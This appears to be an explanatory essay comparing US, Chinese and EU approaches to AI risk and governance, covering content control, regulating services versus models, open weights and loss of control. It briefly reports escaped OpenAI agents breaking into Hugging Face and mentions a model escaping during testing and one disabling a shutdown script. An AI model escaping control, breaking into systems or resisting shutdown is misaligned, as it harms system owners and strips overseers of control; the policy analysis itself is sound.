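*Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 40 American and Chinese government documents and company policies. The team read each text in its original language and sorted its contents using a version of the categories from AGORA, an archive of AI governance documents. They looked separately at which risks the two countries recognise and how they propose to govern them.

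Siddiqui and colleagues found strong or moderate overlap between the two countries' documents in several areas, including concern about opaque algorithms and unreliable systems, and support for involving many groups in governance and using AI itself to improve safety. They propose these areas as starting points for talks between the two governments.

Reading the originals reduces the risk that translation made the texts sound alike, and using shared categories makes the comparison much fairer than picking similar quotations. But the method mainly shows which subjects come up, not how much weight each one gets. The categories are also broad enough to group different aims together. For example, "reliable" output may mean output without invented facts to some officials and output that repeats the party's account of history to others.

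The study describes overlap rather than convergence, since it doesn't measure whether the overlap grew. A researcher could test for convergence by applying the same categories to each of TC260's three annual frameworks and to American documents from the same years. Counting how much text or money goes to each risk would also measure its relative emphasis, which the study doesn't do.

### Content control

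*China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (Business Standard, 2026) reports that China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned in September 2026 that hostile use of AI could endanger political, institutional and ideological security. This is the official reason for treating political content as a safety problem. In this view, a chatbot that undermines trust in the party is a threat to the state, like an attack on a power grid.

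According to Carnegie Endowment (2025), the Chinese Communist Party tends to loosen rules to promote growth when it feels technologically weak and reassert ideological control when it feels strong. If this pattern holds, progress by Chinese developers could increase the share of safety work that goes to political content.

The American and Chinese governments both try to influence what language models say, although Western governments object to China's political tests for chatbots as censorship. America's AI Action Plan tells agencies to buy language models only from developers that keep them free of "top-down ideological bias", and asks the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to check Chinese models for Communist Party talking points. The Chinese rules apply more widely, because they cover chatbots offered to the public, while the American procurement rule covers what the government buys.

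Each government also counts the other as a source of risk. TC260 lists foreign export controls and chip supply cutoffs as AI safety risks. Chen named Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as possible threats to Chinese infrastructure, while American officials look for backdoors in Chinese models. A classifier might label all of this "supply-chain security" and count it as overlap, although the two sides are studying how to protect themselves from each other.

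### Regulating the service or the model

China's main rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt research and development that never reaches the public. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, places duties on providers of general-purpose models, with stricter duties for the most powerful models. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations.

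Under the EU's code of practice, providers must also assign responsibility within the company for overseeing these risks, owning them, monitoring them and checking that the controls work, according to *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report from DG CNECT, the Commission's technology department. They must give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power.

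The Chinese approach suits a regulator concerned with what citizens read, because the harm occurs when a service gives an answer. It also leaves laboratories free to experiment, which fits a policy that puts innovation first. The European approach places duties on developers because thousands of services may run on one model. If that model can help to design a pathogen, its developer is better placed to find and fix the problem than each company that builds on it. A rule about public services also misses dangers that arise earlier, such as a model that escapes during testing. But a computing threshold is a crude measure of danger, and duties on developers may delay harmless models.

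The two approaches create demand for different research. Companies held responsible for a service need filters, watermarks and protection for minors, while those held responsible for a model need tests of dangerous abilities and secure storage for its weights. Part of the difference between the TC260 priorities and the EU tender may come from these needs rather than from disagreement among scientists.

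The gap has narrowed somewhat. The third TC260 framework has separate guidelines for model developers, and under the regulator's 2026 guidelines, developers should be able to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents. American federal policy fits neither approach well because it relies mostly on voluntary tests. California, however, regulates large developers by law.

### Open weights

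Chinese developers argue that open-weight models improve security because defenders can inspect and adapt them. A recent incident supports their argument. After escaped OpenAI agents broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face in July 2026, the company used Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 to investigate because more tightly restricted American models were less useful for the work, The Straits Times reported. Openness also lets Chinese companies win users abroad while American export controls limit their access to chips.

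The main opposing argument is that release is irreversible. The House of Commons committee wants stronger safeguards for irreversible releases.

In its third framework, TC260 identifies safety problems with both open and closed models. It notes that users can disable an open model's safeguards and that no developer can update every copy. It also criticises closed models because a single company sets their safety rules, outsiders can't easily audit them and users can't adjust them. American developers rarely count that last point as a safety problem.

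Official policies don't differ consistently by country. America's 2025 plan encouraged open-weight models, partly to keep them from becoming a Chinese speciality, and the EU exempts most open models from some of its paperwork. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department blocked foreigners from using two of Anthropic's closed models, and by July Beijing was considering export restrictions that might cover Chinese open-weight models, according to RANE's *china beijing explores potential export restrictions on advanced ai models* (2026). China did adopt new export controls, which Concordia AI described in October as "not the end of open weight". Legal scholars at Tongji University in Shanghai have proposed something close to what Western researchers recommend, a permanent centre that would assess open models and give more attention to those that are more capable and more widely spread.

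### How much weight to give loss of control

Xi Jinping's speech in Shanghai in July 2026 contained his first known reference to loss of control as a risk specific to AI, according to DigiChina's *Forum*. The contributor who noted this doubted that Chinese leaders were thinking of misaligned AI in the way Western researchers do. "Controllable" AI has long been a theme of Chinese policy and can mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. There is less doubt about what the officials who wrote the third TC260 framework meant, because it mentions disabling a shutdown script, which is clearly a failure to control the AI itself.

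The US government doesn't clearly give AI safety more weight than the Chinese government does. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) reports that in September 2026 President Trump called efforts to constrain AI a "sick conspiracy", and China's foreign ministry dismissed a proposed slowdown as "fearmongering". Both governments fear losing the AI race if they stop, but both still support some research on controlling AI. A government can oppose a slowdown and still fund that research, so these statements are weak evidence of research priorities.

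Britain and the EU are the most explicit about funding research on loss of control. But even their ability to act on the results is incomplete, which is why British MPs want a legal power to stop dangerous development. AI Safety in China reported that Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences has argued for a similar power, which would let China's central government suspend the development or release of especially dangerous AI under strict conditions to prevent abuse. Chinese legal scholars still disagree about whether the country needs a comprehensive AI law.
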